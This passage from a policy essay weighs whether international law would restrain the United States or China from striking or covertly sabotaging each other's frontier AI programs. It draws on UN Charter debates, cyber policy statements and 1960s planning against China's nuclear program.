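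The attackers still offer legal justifications. The United States called the Caracas raid law enforcement and sent the Security Council a letter about Iran, and Russia invoked Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The General Assembly rejected Russia's claim by 141 votes to 5. As the judges in the Nicaragua case reasoned, a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, but these justifications are poor evidence of restraint. Writing a letter takes little effort, and each of these governments wrote one for an operation it had already chosen. This behavior fits Hurd's theory that states use international law to justify their actions better than Henkin's theory that they generally obey it.

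The longer record is mixed. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro calculate that states have seized over 90 percent less territory per year since the late 1940s than they did in the century before 1928. They credit the outlawing of war for much of this, although nuclear weapons and American power probably contributed. Conquest also differs from a short strike on a single facility. In a 2010 study of attacks and planned attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were most likely to attack or consider attacking when they felt severely threatened by the country concerned, and that they were willing to accept serious consequences. That finding favors the realists on decisions about preventive strikes, which matter most for AI.

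### What Washington and Beijing say

Neither the United States nor China has publicly claimed a right to attack a foreign AI program, but their general positions on preventive force differ widely. In 2002, the United States claimed a broad right to strike early, and it later adopted a flexible test of imminence. In a 2005 paper on UN reform, China said that states should neither amend nor reinterpret Article 51, and that the Security Council should decide how to handle an urgent threat that has not yet become an attack.

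China's practice has been less strict than its principles. It described its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as a defensive counterattack, although Chinese forces crossed the border and fought there for about a month. China also treats Taiwan as an internal matter, and its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides for "non-peaceful means" if peaceful unification becomes impossible. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so China could cripple the American AI industry by blockading or attacking the island. It could deny that the Charter's ban on force between states applied, but the United States and its allies would reject that argument.

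The American position on cyber operations leaves more room for sabotage. Since 2018 the Pentagon has followed a policy called "defend forward", which calls for disrupting malicious cyber activity at its source, including activity below the level of armed conflict. The policy is aimed at hackers, so it would not obviously cover a company training a model. But in 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that state practice did not support a general ban under customary international law on entering another country's networks without consent. An American lawyer could use that statement to defend a careful operation against a Chinese data center.

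China says that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. In a 2021 position paper, it urged caution about applying the rules on self-defense and armed conflict there, arguing that this could turn cyberspace into a battlefield. China's view of sovereignty would make it hard for China to justify sabotaging an American AI company. But American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered American energy, water and transport networks to prepare for disruptive attacks in a crisis. China denied this. If the accusation is true, China's strict view of sovereignty has not stopped it from preparing sabotage.

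### Open strikes or deniable sabotage

Fear of retaliation is the strongest reason to expect that the United States and China will not fire missiles at each other's data centers, and it is a much stronger deterrent than any legal rule. In 1964 American leaders worried about escalation even though the United States could have devastated China, which had no nuclear weapons. China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons or with attacks on American bases, satellites and data centers.

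Law could still make an open strike harder by dividing the attacker's allies. Under a 1960 agreement, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese bases, unless they are for Japan's defense. A Japanese government that feared Chinese missiles would have good reason to refuse, and the weak legal case for the strike would make refusing easier. The United States could instead use submarines or bombers based at home, but a longer war would be difficult without Japan's help.

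A country without nuclear weapons or powerful friends has less protection. If it hosted a frontier AI program that the United States or China considered dangerous, the attacker would have less reason to fear retaliation. The wars against Iran suggest that legal objections alone would not prevent a strike.

Sabotage avoids most of the pressures through which law works. The attacker needs no foreign bases, asks no other government for support and may never have to explain itself to the public. The American statute on covert action contributes to this, because it forbids a president to authorize violations of the Constitution or of American statutes but does not mention international law. Government lawyers still review such operations, but in secret, and only their superiors can hold them to a strict reading of the law.

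The planners of the 1960s understood this attraction. Kennedy's anonymous airplane would have spared him a legal argument, and Rowen thought Beijing might prefer to say nothing about a secret attack. Robert Johnson also considered covert action the most politically feasible option, but warned that few people would believe Taiwan had acted without American approval. He thought China might retaliate against Taiwan, or might hide the damage so that Washington could not tell whether the attack had worked. A government that poisons a rival's model faces both risks, because the rival may identify the culprit and retaliate in kind, or quietly restore a backup and continue training.
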